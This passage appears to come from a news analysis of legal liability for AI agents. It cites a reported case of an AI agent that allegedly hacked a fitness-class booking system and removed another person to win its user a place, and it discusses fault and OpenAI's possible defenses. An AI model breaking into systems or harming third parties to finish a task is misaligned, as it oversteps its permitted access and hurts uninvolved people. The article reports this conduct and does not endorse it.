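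Smaller incidents could raise similar questions. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The model's developer, the company that built the agent, the cloud provider and the user could all blame one another. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, would let courts infer fault just from the fact that a self-driving car ran a red light. Courts could treat an agent that breaks into a booking system the same way.

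If a hacked company did get to court, OpenAI would lose most of the defenses it used in *Raine*, because the plaintiff would not have agreed to the terms of use, misused ChatGPT or had a history that explained the break-in. OpenAI would have to rely mainly on the care it took, and would have more reason to argue that nobody yet knows how to stop models from behaving this way.
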